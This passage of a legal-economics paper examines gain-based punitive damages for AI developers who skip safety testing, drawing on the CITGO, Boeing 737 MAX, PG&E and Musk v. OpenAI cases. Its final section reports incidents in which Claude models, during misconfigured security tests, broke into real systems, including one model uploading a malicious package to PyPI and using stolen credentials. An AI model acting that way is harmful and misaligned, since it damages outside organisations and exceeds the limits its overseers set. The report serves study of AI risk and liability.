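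The firefighting contract specified how many people the company had to employ, so the saving would have been easy to calculate. Companies that hold personal data often promise only "reasonable" security, so a court has to decide what that would have cost. If an AI developer is accused of testing too little, a court would likewise have to decide what adequate testing would have cost, unless a rule or the developer's own framework specifies the test.

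*Mainstreaming Unjust Enrichment and Restitution in Data Security Law* (Hu, 2023) gives examples of what a company might save by leaving data unencrypted, not fixing well-known software flaws or having no internal compliance programme. Victims could argue that they should recover these savings if the company owed them a duty to protect their data and knowingly chose security below the expected standard. Courts disagree about whether companies owe this duty.

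The saving may also be very small. Chao mentions the credit-reporting company Equifax, which lost the personal data of 143 million people after failing to install a software patch available for more than two months. Installing one patch probably costs little, so taking away that saving would hardly affect a large company. A court could instead count the cost of the staff and systems needed to make sure the patch was installed. The court would face the same choice if an engineer forgot to turn on an AI monitoring tool.

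Hu focuses on a different claim, in which customers recover what they paid for security they did not get. If $10 of the price was for data security, they could recover the full $10 even if the market value of that security was only $8. Federal appeals courts disagree about how customers must prove this. One allowed a claim to proceed without evidence that any specific part of the price was for security, and another dismissed a claim because the customer had not identified such a part. This approach might work for an AI developer that charged extra for a tested system, but it would leave out the profit from launching earlier.

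### Profit from launching earlier

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* that a social media platform's profit from harmful recommendations is much easier to identify and quantify than the harm. A platform can show different recommendations to different users and compare the advertising income. But an AI developer releases a particular system only once, so nobody can observe what the developer would have earned by launching six weeks later.

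The court would have to estimate the developer's gain from forecasts and sales. The Science Advisory Board suggested two sources for a company's expected profit: the business plan that persuaded its executives and board, and the average profits of comparable ventures. For an AI developer, these ventures could include its own earlier launches.

An early launch can affect sales long after the company could lawfully have started. The Science Advisory Board gives the example of a company that starts six months too early in a business where sales normally take a year to reach their full level. For 18 months, its sales are higher than they would have been if it had waited.

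Suppose that in the running example weekly profit rises steadily for 12 weeks after launch and then levels off at about $6.7 million. Launching six weeks early adds $40 million in profit, but only $10 million of it arrives before the lawful launch date. The other $30 million arrives over the next 12 weeks, while sales are still higher than they would have been with a lawful launch. A court that counted only the first six weeks would put the total gain at $20 million, including the saved cost of the test. It would award $200 million, which would be too little to stop the developer from skipping the test.

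The developer might reply that the early launch only brought its sales forward. If it also replaces the system six weeks earlier, it earns the same lifetime profit six weeks sooner. With a lifetime profit of $2 billion and a return of 10% a year, the gain is then about $22 million instead of $40 million. This reply fails if the system's useful life ends on a date the developer does not control, such as when a rival releases a better system, because the early launch then adds six weeks of sales.

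Releasing a product first may be worth more to a developer than the extra days of sales. If OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, as the complaint alleges, one day's revenue would probably understate what it hoped to gain. Internal messages about why the date mattered might be better evidence, though they would rarely include a dollar amount.

The court must also choose between the gain the developer expected and the gain it actually made. The Science Advisory Board gives the example of a company that illegally develops a wetland for a business that then loses money. The company broke the law because it expected a profit, but a penalty equal to its actual profit would be zero. The board's experts could not agree on a general rule, and they warned officials against choosing whichever method gives the largest or smallest penalty.

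For near misses, an award based on the developer's expected gain deters better than one based on its actual gain, because the near miss may destroy the profit. Suppose the developer has to withdraw its system before it has earned any of the extra $40 million. Its actual gain is then only the $10 million testing cost, and the award is $100 million. But courts make these awards only after near misses, so a developer deciding whether to run the test would know that it would keep all the profit from a successful early launch. Basing the award on the developer's forecasts avoids this problem. A developer might lower its forecasts in response, but it also needs forecasts that will persuade its board and investors.

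### Customers who stay

The value of customers won by an early launch depends on how long they stay. Suppose the developer gains 200,000 subscribers who would otherwise have chosen a rival, and makes $100 of profit a year from each. At a 10% discount rate, they are worth about $73 million if a fifth of them leave each year, and about $37 million if half do. Either amount would greatly increase the $50 million gain, but the developer may have only a few months of cancellation data when the case comes to court.

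The Science Advisory Board was sceptical of such claims. It pointed out that market share is valuable only if it increases profits, and that it is often hard to show that a company gained share because it broke the rules. The longer the supposed effect lasts, the more speculative the estimate becomes, and the board doubted that a claim of permanent gains would survive scrutiny. A cautious court might count only the first year's $20 million profit from these subscribers, but the award would then be too small if many of them stayed longer.

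### Developers that lose money

A developer can gain by skipping a test even if it loses money overall. If it loses $950 million but would have lost $1 billion with the test, its gain is $50 million.

The gain is harder to calculate if launching earlier increases the developer's losses. A developer might give most users free access, and lose money every additional week, because investors will pay more for a company with more users. Its accounts would show no profit from the early launch, but its shares would be worth more, so a court that looked only at the accounts would miss the developer's reason for skipping the test.

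Investors pay more for a company with more users because they expect future profits from those users. The increase in company value therefore overlaps with the profit from launching earlier and from customers who stay, and adding them together would count the same money more than once. The court should either estimate the future profits directly or use the increase in company value.

If skipping a test raises a company's share price, the gain goes to its existing shareholders, who may include the executives who made the decision. Executives' stakes can be large. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). An award against the company lowers the value of its shares, but executives who have already sold theirs keep the gain, while investors who bought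 at the higher price bear part of the award without having benefited.

### The calculation in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Brockman was testifying in a lawsuit in which an economist had used OpenAI's value to calculate a wrongful gain. Elon Musk, who donated to OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit, accused the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and being unjustly enriched, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Local News Matters reported that he sought disgorgement of up to $134 billion.

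The economist, C. Paul Wazzan, used a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI, according to Drew's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*. Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines* explains that Wazzan took the value of OpenAI's for-profit business, worked out the nonprofit's share of it, and attributed 50–75% of that share to Musk's money and other contributions. This produced a gain of $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion. He separately estimated Microsoft's gain at $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

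Much of the range comes from the percentage he attributed to Musk. If the low estimate uses 50% and the high one 75%, he valued the nonprofit's share at between $131 billion and $146 billion. Those valuations differ by only 11%, while moving from 50% to 75% raises the result by half.

OpenAI's lawyers called the method unreliable and asked the judge to exclude it. The company also argued that Musk could recover no more than he had donated. An advisory jury considered liability first, and the judge alone was to decide on any remedy afterwards. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case therefore did not settle whether a court should measure such a gain by the company's value or by the original donations.

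A court in a near-miss case would have to decide how much of a developer's value came from launching one system six weeks early. That share is likely to be far smaller than the share of OpenAI's value that Wazzan had to attribute to one early donor. For a company worth $500 billion, a $50 million gain is 0.01% of its value, too little to detect in a valuation or a share price. For a developer of that size, the forecasts it used to choose the launch date would be better evidence.

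## Penalties that were set by money saved on safety

After the verdict in *Musk v. OpenAI*, no court had to calculate the gain. In three other American cases, judges or prosecutors tried to calculate what a company had saved by neglecting safety. The cases followed an oil spill, a pair of plane crashes and a gas explosion. All three concerned penalties owed to the government rather than punitive damages, but a court setting a gain-based award would have to make a similar calculation.

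### CITGO's wastewater tanks

In 2006 a rainstorm overwhelmed two wastewater tanks at CITGO's oil refinery in Lake Charles, Louisiana. More than two million gallons of oil spilled into nearby waterways. The spill closed a navigation channel for ten days and damaged over 100 acres of marsh.

CITGO had ignored or delayed acting on warnings for about ten years, as Judge Southwick recounts in *United States of America v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation* (2013). A supervisor asked for a third tank in 1996. An engineer warned the following year that the system barely had room for stormwater, and consultants recommended a third tank in 2002. CITGO started building it in 2005 and finished after the spill. Meanwhile, it let oil and sludge build up in its two existing tanks. Their contents stood at 17 feet on the day of the storm, although the company's procedures called for 5.5 feet before a storm.

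The federal government sued CITGO under the Clean Water Act, which requires judges to consider the violator's economic benefit when they set a penalty. CITGO admitted liability, so the two-week trial was only about money. The company put its benefit at $719. The government put it at $83 million and asked for a penalty of $247 million. The trial judge found the exact saving "almost impossible to determine," concluded that it lay between the two estimates, and imposed a penalty of $6 million.

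In 2013 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, threw out the penalty. The court counted the money CITGO had saved by putting off equipment and maintenance as a gain, though the company gained nothing from the spill itself. It held that a judge generally has to reasonably approximate that saving, even when this is difficult.

On the second attempt, the trial judge arrived at $91.7 million, according to the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation* (2018). The judge listed what CITGO should have bought: a third and a fourth storage tank, an aeration tank and a device for separating oil from water. The judge then calculated what delaying these purchases had been worth to CITGO, using a cost of capital (what a company pays lenders and investors for their money) of 10.04% a year.

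CITGO disputed both steps. It argued that a third tank alone would have prevented the overflow. The government's expert replied that the refinery needed a fourth, because it had to take tanks out of service for maintenance. One of the three appeal judges accepted the fourth tank but thought the rest of the equipment was merely good practice, and would have sent the case back for a new calculation. An AI developer could similarly argue that one cheap test would have prevented the near miss, when the plaintiffs want to count the cost of a whole testing programme.

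CITGO also wanted a much lower interest rate, and the rate can affect the calculated gain as much as the choice of equipment does. Before tax and inflation, a company that puts off spending $50 million for ten years gains about $80 million at 10.04% a year, but only about $31 million at 5%. The appeals court refused to choose between the two sides' financial experts and left the trial judge's rate in place.

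A court calculated the gain, even though the estimates it started with differed by a factor of more than 100,000. But it needed two rounds of fact-finding and two appeals, and the case lasted almost ten years.

### A penalty smaller than the gain

The trial judge also found CITGO grossly negligent, but set the penalty at $81 million, about $11 million less than the gain. The government appealed, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the penalty. It held that a judge who starts from the economic benefit may adjust the penalty down as well as up, and presumed that this judge had given CITGO some credit for spending $65 million on the clean-up.

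The spill cost CITGO at least $149 million, including the clean-up and another $3 million that it owed Louisiana, so in hindsight the delay lost the company money. A commentary on JD Supra, a website for legal articles, concluded that breaking the law had been economically rational for CITGO, but it left out the clean-up and the $3 million.

CITGO had to decide before the storm, however. If it expected to pay $149 million after a spill, delaying was profitable as long as it thought the chance of having to pay was below about 62% (ignoring when it saved and paid the money). CITGO said it had designed the plant to withstand a once-in-25-years storm. If only a storm that strong could cause a spill, the chance of one during the ten years after the supervisor's request was about 34%, and cancelling the gain would have required payments of about $270 million after the spill. The true chance was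 probably higher, and the necessary payment therefore lower, because a weaker storm might have made such full tanks overflow.

A scaled gain award includes compensation, so crediting CITGO for the clean-up is compatible with it. The penalty was too small because the judge started from the gain without dividing it by the probability of liability.

Without the finding of gross negligence, the Clean Water Act would have limited the penalty to $1,100 per barrel spilled. CITGO spilled about 54,000 barrels, so it would have owed at most about $59 million, well below its gain. A limit based on harm can therefore prevent a court from taking away the whole gain when the accident turns out to be fairly small.

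### Boeing's saving on simulator training

Two technical pilots at Boeing misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, a system that affected the 737 MAX's flight controls. The FAA group they deceived, which decides how much training pilots need, approved cheaper, less rigorous training. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS.

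In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed not to prosecute the charge if the company met certain conditions. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* put Boeing's gain at $243.6 million, which was Boeing's own estimate of what full-flight simulator training for the 737 MAX would have cost. The federal sentencing guidelines allowed a penalty between one and two times that amount, based on a score for how blameworthy the company was. The prosecutors accepted the bottom of the range, so the penalty equalled the gain. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families.

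The gain figure does not depend on how many people died, so it would have been the same if MCAS had frightened passengers but killed no one. This makes gain an attractive measure after a near miss. The prosecutors could also take the figure directly from Boeing.

But $243.6 million covers only the cost of the training, not any profit on planes that airlines would not have bought if their pilots had needed simulator sessions. The people involved may also have had a smaller sum in mind. City A.M.'s *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* quotes a 2014 message in which one employee told another that more demanding training would cost "tens of millions of dollars." A penalty based on that estimate would have been far too small to deter the company if the company as a whole expected to save $243.6 million.

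### The families' demand for a fine based on loss

The victims' families wanted a fine at least about fifty times the original penalty. Federal law normally limits a company's fine to $500,000 for an offence like this one, but the Alternative Fines Act allows a fine of up to twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is greater. A court can't use this higher limit if calculating it would "unduly complicate or prolong" the sentencing.

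Paul Cassell is a law professor who represents many of the families. His letter to prosecutors, *Follow-Up from the Victims' Families on a Fine and Related Issues* (Cassell, 2024), put the loss at $12.39 billion and the maximum fine at $24.78 billion. About $8.76 billion of the loss fell on Boeing's customers. The remaining $3.63 billion was for the 346 deaths, at about $10.5 million each, based on the value the Department of Transportation puts on preventing a death. Cassell proposed that a court suspend most of the fine if Boeing spent the money on safety, compliance and an independent monitor.

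Cassell argued that the guidelines let a court use the gain instead of the loss only if it cannot reasonably determine the loss. Nothing in the 2021 agreement suggested that the loss was impossible to determine. The agreement described the $1.77 billion for airlines as compensation for "direct pecuniary harm," and doubling that amount alone would allow a fine of $3.54 billion. Boeing could have replied that the Act covers only financial losses and that the value placed on a life is not one. Cassell acknowledged that at least one district court had read the Act this way, but he thought the Act's wording supported him.

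He also disputed the prosecutors' figure for the gain. He used net profit instead of the cost of training and got just over $3 billion, about twelve times as much. His estimate of the total loss fell by only about 14% when he replaced the government's value of a life with researchers' estimate of the cost of a homicide. So the gain is not always easier to estimate than the harm. But the families were measuring harm that had already happened, and a jury in a near-miss case would have to estimate how much harm a catastrophe would have caused.

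In May 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and two months later they proposed a guilty plea. They kept their figure of $243.6 million and doubled it to reach a maximum fine of $487.2 million, with credit for the half that Boeing had already paid, according to the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024). A prosecutor told the judge that the terms rested on the best facts the government could prove beyond a reasonable doubt, according to Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024). Plaintiffs seeking punitive damages would not have to meet that criminal standard.

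The judge rejected the plea in December 2024, partly because it let Boeing veto the choice of an independent monitor. Prosecutors then agreed to drop the charge. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) kept the $487.2 million penalty, added $444.5 million for the families and required Boeing to spend $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

No court has decided which measure was right. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed with the families that the deal failed to hold Boeing properly accountable, but he dismissed the charge because he could not replace the prosecutors' view of the public interest with his own. He held that the families' objections to the fine would not change this even if valid. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge without ruling on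 whether the gain figure was correct. It denied a rehearing in May, according to the Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that payments from the newer fund were about to begin in September and that the two funds for families now total $944.5 million.

### PG&E's pipelines

In September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors charged the company with 11 counts of breaking rules on pipeline testing and record-keeping and one count of obstructing the investigation.

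Prosecutors sought a $562 million fine from PG&E under the Alternative Fines Act. They calculated it by doubling $281 million, PG&E's post-explosion estimate of the cost of meeting safety standards (Egelko 2016, *San Francisco Chronicle*). They had also asked for a fine based on the victims' losses, but the court dismissed that request because proving the losses would be unduly complicated, according to the law firm Bracewell's *U.S. Drops $562 Million Alternative Fines Act Allegation Against PG&E*.

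This supports the view that courts find gains easier to handle than losses. But in August 2016, while the jury was deliberating, prosecutors dropped the gain-based claim as well. The judge soon approved the change, and the maximum fine fell to $6 million, as described in KQED's *Prosecutors Dramatically Slash Potential Fines in PG&E Case*. That is $500,000 for each of the 12 counts.

The prosecutors gave no immediate explanation. Bracewell thought they were responding to PG&E's challenge to a planned second stage of the trial. In ABC30's *Judge cuts potential fine after California pipeline blast*, the law professor Robert Weisberg suggested they may have feared annoying jurors by seeking so much money and taking up so much more of their time. If he is right, part of the problem was that a gain-based fine required another hearing. A court might also need one in a punitive damages case.

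The $281 million figure was open to challenge too. Some of that money may have been for work unrelated to the charges. If PG&E eventually did the work, it had only delayed the cost. With a delay of five years and a return of 10% a year, the gain would have been about $107 million, and the maximum fine about $213 million.

### Whether neglecting safety paid

The table compares the three cases. In each of them the gain is a cost that the company avoided or delayed.

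| Company | Gain, and where the figure came from | Harm | Penalty based on the gain | Penalty as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITGO | $91.7 million, from the cost of missing equipment and a 10.04% cost of capital | About 54,000 barrels of oil spilled, over 100 acres of marsh damaged | $81 million | 88% |
| Boeing | $243.6 million, from Boeing's estimate of the cost of simulator training | 346 deaths; total loss of $12.39 billion by the families' estimate | $243.6 million in 2021, raised to $487.2 million in 2025 | 100%, then 200% |
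| PG&E | $281 million, from PG&E's estimate of the cost of meeting safety standards | 8 deaths, 58 injuries, 38 homes destroyed | None; prosecutors dropped the claim, leaving a maximum fine of $6 million | At most 2% |

Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies corporate crime, told ABC30 that a crime becomes profitable if the fine is no larger than the gain. This is true if the fine is the only cost, but companies also pay compensation after accidents. Boeing's penalty was less than a tenth of the $2.51 billion it agreed to pay in 2021. Including later payments, the penalties and compensation under its agreements total about $3.2 billion, thirteen times what it saved on training.

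Even so, skipping a safety measure can look profitable in advance. Suppose someone at Boeing had foreseen the whole $3.2 billion but put the chance of paying it at 1%. The expected cost would have been $32 million, far less than the $243.6 million saving. Saving the money would have made financial sense unless the chance was above about 7.6%.

Suppose instead that the FAA had discovered the deception before anyone was hurt. Boeing would have owed no compensation for crashes, and a fine limited to twice its gain could have deterred the company only if it expected at least a 50% chance of having to pay.

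A near miss is closer to this second situation, because it causes little compensable harm. In the running example, twice the gain is $100 million. Even with the $10 million of compensation added, the developer's expected payment is only $11 million, so it would still skip the test. Using the loss instead would not help, because the Act refers to losses that result from the offence, and the near miss caused only $10 million of harm. None of the three calculations accounted for the chance that the company would never have to pay.

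Boeing's later conduct offers some evidence about whether the 2021 agreement changed its behaviour. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in mid-flight that January, prosecutors concluded that the company had failed to set up an adequate programme for preventing fraud. By 2025 they thought the programme had improved considerably, although the judge doubted that Boeing could be trusted to choose its own compliance consultant. None of this shows how Boeing would have behaved under a penalty ten times larger.

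It is also unclear whose decision the penalty should have influenced. The 2021 agreement blamed two pilots for the deception and found that senior management had not facilitated it. The families blamed top executives, and City A.M. cites Reuters reporting that managers had told engineers to avoid designs that would require more training. If executives chose to save money, a larger penalty gives them a direct reason to choose differently. If two employees acted alone, it can deter only by giving the company a reason to supervise its staff more closely.

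### What notorious cases leave out

People know about these three companies because their accidents were so serious. A company that neglected safety and had no accident kept its saving, and no court calculated it. Suppose 100 refineries each save $90 million by putting off new tanks, and five of them have spills that cost them $150 million each. Together the 100 refineries save $9 billion and pay $750 million, so waiting is very profitable on average. Someone who looked only at the five with spills would see a loss of $60 million each.

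The same selection can make penalties look less effective than they are. A refinery that built its tanks on time because it feared a penalty never ends up in court. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to compare how companies behaved under larger and smaller penalties, including companies that never had an accident.

The cases also provide little evidence about whether private plaintiffs could prove a gain. The government could pay for experts and years of litigation against CITGO, and it had enough leverage over Boeing to get it to agree to a figure. The victims of a small AI accident might have neither advantage, although the prospect of a large award could attract lawyers willing to pay for the experts.

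None of the three penalties took away profit from selling a product sooner, which EPA's BEN model also leaves out. Cassell tried to go beyond the saved cost by estimating Boeing's profits at $3 billion, but no judge ruled on the estimate.

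## What is lost when the gain is small relative to the risk

In the running example, skipping the test gains the developer $50 million and costs everyone else an expected $2.001 billion, a net loss to society of about $1.95 billion. If the court bases the award on the gain and slightly underestimates the $50 million, the developer can still profit from skipping the test, and society bears that loss. Polinsky and Shavell consider this a strong reason to base liability on the harm.

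### Why a small mistake about the gain matters

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act. If the court estimates the gain at $950 and awards that amount, the person still profits by $50, whether the act does $2,000 or $200,000 of harm. If liability were based on harm instead, an act that did $200,000 of harm would be profitable only if the court valued that harm at less than $1,000.

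In their model, published in its final form in 1994, each person decides whether to do something that is certain to bring them a gain g and cause a harm h. Both amounts vary from person to person, and everyone knows their own. The act is good for society if g exceeds h. The court estimates each amount with a random error that averages zero. Under negligence, it holds people liable if it estimates that their gain is lower than the harm. It then awards one of those two estimates as damages. People who would exactly break even do not act.

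If courts make no errors, both measures lead everyone to the right decision. To measure the effect of errors, Polinsky and Shavell calculated results for one million people whose gains and harms range independently from $1 to $100. Welfare is the total gain minus the total harm from the acts people carry out.

| Largest error in the court's estimates | Welfare if liability is based on gain | Welfare if liability is based on harm |
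|---|---|---|
| None | $16.665 million | $16.665 million |
| $1 for gain, $1 for harm | $11.270 million (32% lower) | $16.658 million (under 1% lower) |
| $1 for gain, $25 for harm | $10.795 million (35% lower) | $15.948 million (4% lower) |

An error of $1 does so much damage because any underestimate of the gain makes the act profitable. The court's estimate is equally likely to be $1 too low, correct or $1 too high, so the court underestimates the gain for about a third of people. Those people go ahead even if they gain $2 by doing $100 of harm, and welfare falls by about a third. Measuring gains to the nearest cent would not help if a third of the estimates were still a cent too low. By contrast, a small error about the harm changes someone's decision only if their gain and the harm are nearly equal, so the wrong decision reduces welfare only slightly.

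These figures assume that people know the court's mistake before they act. Suppose the developer in the running example knows only that the court is equally likely to award $400 million or $600 million instead of the correct $500 million. The errors cancel out, so its expected payment is still $50 million. Polinsky and Shavell show that harm-based liability also does better when people cannot predict the errors, but for a different reason. Some errors make the gain look larger than the harm, so the court finds no negligence and the injurer pays nothing, though in the running example that would take a fortyfold error.

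Their objection is therefore strongest when developers can predict the errors. If courts regularly counted the money a developer saved by skipping a test but not the profit it made by launching earlier, developers would learn to expect this, and the errors would never average out. Prosecutors made a similar omission with Boeing when they counted only its saving on pilot training.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that the gain can be easier to measure than the harm, as it may be when a factory saves money by not installing pollution controls and harms its neighbours. They still think a rough estimate of the harm may be the better basis for liability, because it is likely to deter the factory whenever the harm is much larger than the saving.

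### How wrong each estimate can be

In the model, harm-based liability provably does better than gain-based liability when the court's errors about the harm are small enough, whatever the size of its errors about the gain. Larger errors about the harm can reverse the result. Suppose an act is worth $60 to the injurer and does $50 of harm, so society is better off if it happens. The court estimates the harm at $80 and the gain at $55, and wrongly finds negligence. An $80 award would prevent the act, but a $55 award would not, so society would be $10 better off with the smaller award.

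Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI can be off by much more than those in the simulation. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes a profound disagreement between researchers who see a highly probable and imminent threat to human existence and others who think such fears are overblown. Two expert witnesses could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 or more. Polinsky and Shavell's proof does not show which measure is better in that case.

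Even if the court misjudges the expected harm, a harm-based award deters a developer from skipping a test as long as the court's estimate is higher than the developer's gain. How far the court can underestimate the harm therefore depends on the ratio of expected harm to gain. In the running example, the expected harm is 40 times the gain, so the court can underestimate it almost 40-fold. The table shows how this limit changes with the gain if the expected harm stays at $2.001 billion.

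| Gain from skipping the test | Scaled gain award | Underestimate of the harm at which a harm-based award stops deterring |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50 million | 400-fold |
| $50 million | $500 million | 40-fold |
| $500 million | $5 billion | 4-fold |
| $1.8 billion | $18 billion | 1.1-fold |

Unless the court adds a margin, any underestimate of the gain makes the scaled gain award too low in every one of these rows. The harm-based award is almost as sensitive to error when the gain is close to the expected harm, but far less sensitive when the gain is small.

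The scaled gain award also depends on the probability of liability, an estimate that does not appear in Polinsky and Shavell's model. If the court puts this probability at 10% when it is actually 8%, it awards $500 million and the developer expects to pay $40 million, which is $10 million less than it gains by skipping the test. With the same mistake, a developer facing a harm-based award of $20.01 billion would expect to pay $1.6 billion. Even if it could pay no more than $10 billion, it would expect to pay $800 million.

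A developer can also lower the probability of a near miss. Suppose it skips the test and spends $10 million on filters that halve that probability but do nothing to prevent the catastrophe. If courts keep awarding $500 million, its expected payment falls to $25 million, and it comes out $15 million ahead. Under a harm-based award, its expected payment would still be about $1 billion.

Courts can overestimate the harm as well. An unnecessary test wastes $50 million, while skipping a test that should have been run costs society $1.95 billion, so unnecessary tests would have to be about 39 times as common as wrongly skipped ones to do the same damage. Harm-based awards compare less favourably if developers respond to overestimates by abandoning useful systems, since society then loses everything those systems would have contributed.

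### Careful developers that release too much

A careful developer pays nothing under a gain-based award, so it may release too many systems. Suppose it could release up to three versions of a system each year, each with $30 million of expected harm even when the developer is careful. The first would earn $200 million, the second $80 million and the third $20 million. The developer should stop after the second, because the third's expected harm exceeds its earnings by $10 million. It would stop there under strict liability, because it would have to pay for the expected harm, but under negligence it would release all three.

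Harm-based awards would not change this under a negligence rule, because a court awards no damages against a developer who was careful. But a court that bases awards on the gain gives up the option of correcting the problem through strict liability, which would discourage the first version too.

How serious this loss is depends on whether negligence law covers the decision to release a system. Weil compares an AI negligence case to a lawsuit over a pedestrian hit by an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

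Ramakrishnan agrees about driving. He says few judges would let a jury hold a truck driver liable for taking a longer route because it was prettier. But he thinks people do not accept the release of a dangerous AI system the way they accept ordinary driving risks. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case about a drug company to support his view that merely selling too dangerous a product can be negligent. He found no case in which an AI developer, sued over its model's dangerous behaviour, had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

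If Ramakrishnan is right, a gain-based award can discourage the third release. The precaution the developer failed to take is withholding the release, so its gain is the whole $20 million profit. With a 10% probability of liability, an award of $200 million would cancel that gain. But the jury would first have to recognize that this version's $30 million of expected harm exceeded its profit. Few juries could estimate a catastrophic risk that precisely. If they estimated the expected harm at three times its true value, they would also condemn the second version, which earns $80 million and should be released.

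### Safeguards that no court requires

Weil argues that liability should encourage the best precautions, not just reasonable ones. Gain-based awards do little to encourage a safeguard that no court would yet expect, because leaving it out is not negligent.

Gain-based awards also do little to reward a negligent developer for limiting the danger. Suppose the developer skips the test but could spend $5 million on an emergency shutdown system that halves the chance of catastrophe. Under harm-based awards, the system would save it about $1 billion in expected payments. A scaled gain award depends on the $50 million gain, which the system does not change. If the court deducted the system's cost from the gain, the award would fall by $50 million and the expected payment by $5 million, just enough to cover that cost.

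Inventing a safeguard can even cost the inventor money. Suppose a developer discovers a new way to monitor its systems that would cost $20 million per release. Nobody could blame it for not using the method before the discovery, but afterwards a court might find it negligent unless it spent the $20 million each time. A developer that paid for expected harm under strict liability would still want to make the discovery if the method prevented more harm than it cost.

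Customers also put some pressure on developers, since they can leave one whose system harms them. As Weil points out, this pressure does not protect people who have no dealings with the company, and they would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe.

Uncertainty about the law gives companies another incentive to take precautions. Ramakrishnan expects their lawyers to recommend meeting or exceeding the industry's best safety practices, because this would help persuade a jury that the company had been careful. The size of the award affects how much a company will spend to follow that advice. Suppose a near miss has a 10% chance of happening, and extra safeguards would lower the developer's chance of losing the resulting lawsuit by ten percentage points. The safeguards are then worth $5 million to the developer if the award is $500 million, and about $200 million if it is $20.01 billion. The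 larger sum could pay for valuable research, though the developer might also spend it on paperwork that impresses juries without improving safety.

### Lapses that save almost nothing

Some dangerous omissions save little money. Suppose the developer skips a $100,000 check instead of a $50 million test, with the same consequences. Dividing the saving by the 10% probability of liability gives a total award of $1 million. The victims' compensation alone is $10 million, so the formula adds no punitive damages.

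Omitting the check saves $100,000 but leads to $1 million in expected compensation, so a developer that thought about the check would run it. If the check was omitted, somebody probably forgot it. Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, point out that even reasonable people have lapses. Drivers and doctors cannot simply choose a level of care and keep to it, because the care they actually take varies by chance. Courts still hold them liable for the resulting injuries. Cooter and Porat think this distorts incentives, and they propose allowing a "lapse defense" in some circumstances.

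A company can affect how often its employees' lapses cause harm. Suppose the developer's staff forget the check in one release out of ten, and a second review team, costing $5 million per release, would reduce this to one in a hundred. The team would prevent about $180 million of expected harm per release. But each forgotten check costs the developer $1 million in expected compensation, so the team would save it only $90,000 per release, and the developer does not hire the team. The developer would hire the team if it had to pay for the expected harm.

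A court could fix this by treating the missing review team as the untaken precaution. The gain is then $5 million per release. Without the team, there is a 10% chance that somebody forgets the check and, if that happens, a 10% chance of a near miss and a successful lawsuit, so the probability of liability is 1%. The scaled gain award becomes $500 million. The same accident could lead to no punitive damages or to $490 million, depending on which omission the court blames. To get the larger amount, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have had a review team and show how often staff forgot the check.

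### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions for each test said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

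Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner and reports that neither company knew about it. That gives no reason to think either was trying to save money. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran.

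If a victim sued and the court blamed the failure to check the connections, the gain might be no more than the few hours of an engineer's time saved by skipping the check. If the court blamed the lack of live monitoring, the gain would be the avoided cost of monitoring a large testing programme. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 test runs.

A harm-based award would raise the harder question of whether these incidents were near misses. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. In a later simulated exercise, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. But Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they did. A jury could reasonably draw very different conclusions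 from these facts about the risk of catastrophe.

The incidents also show how much the probability of liability can depend on whether the developer finds and discloses the harm. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations affected in the incidents it knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They could hardly have sued if Anthropic had not searched its own records and told them.

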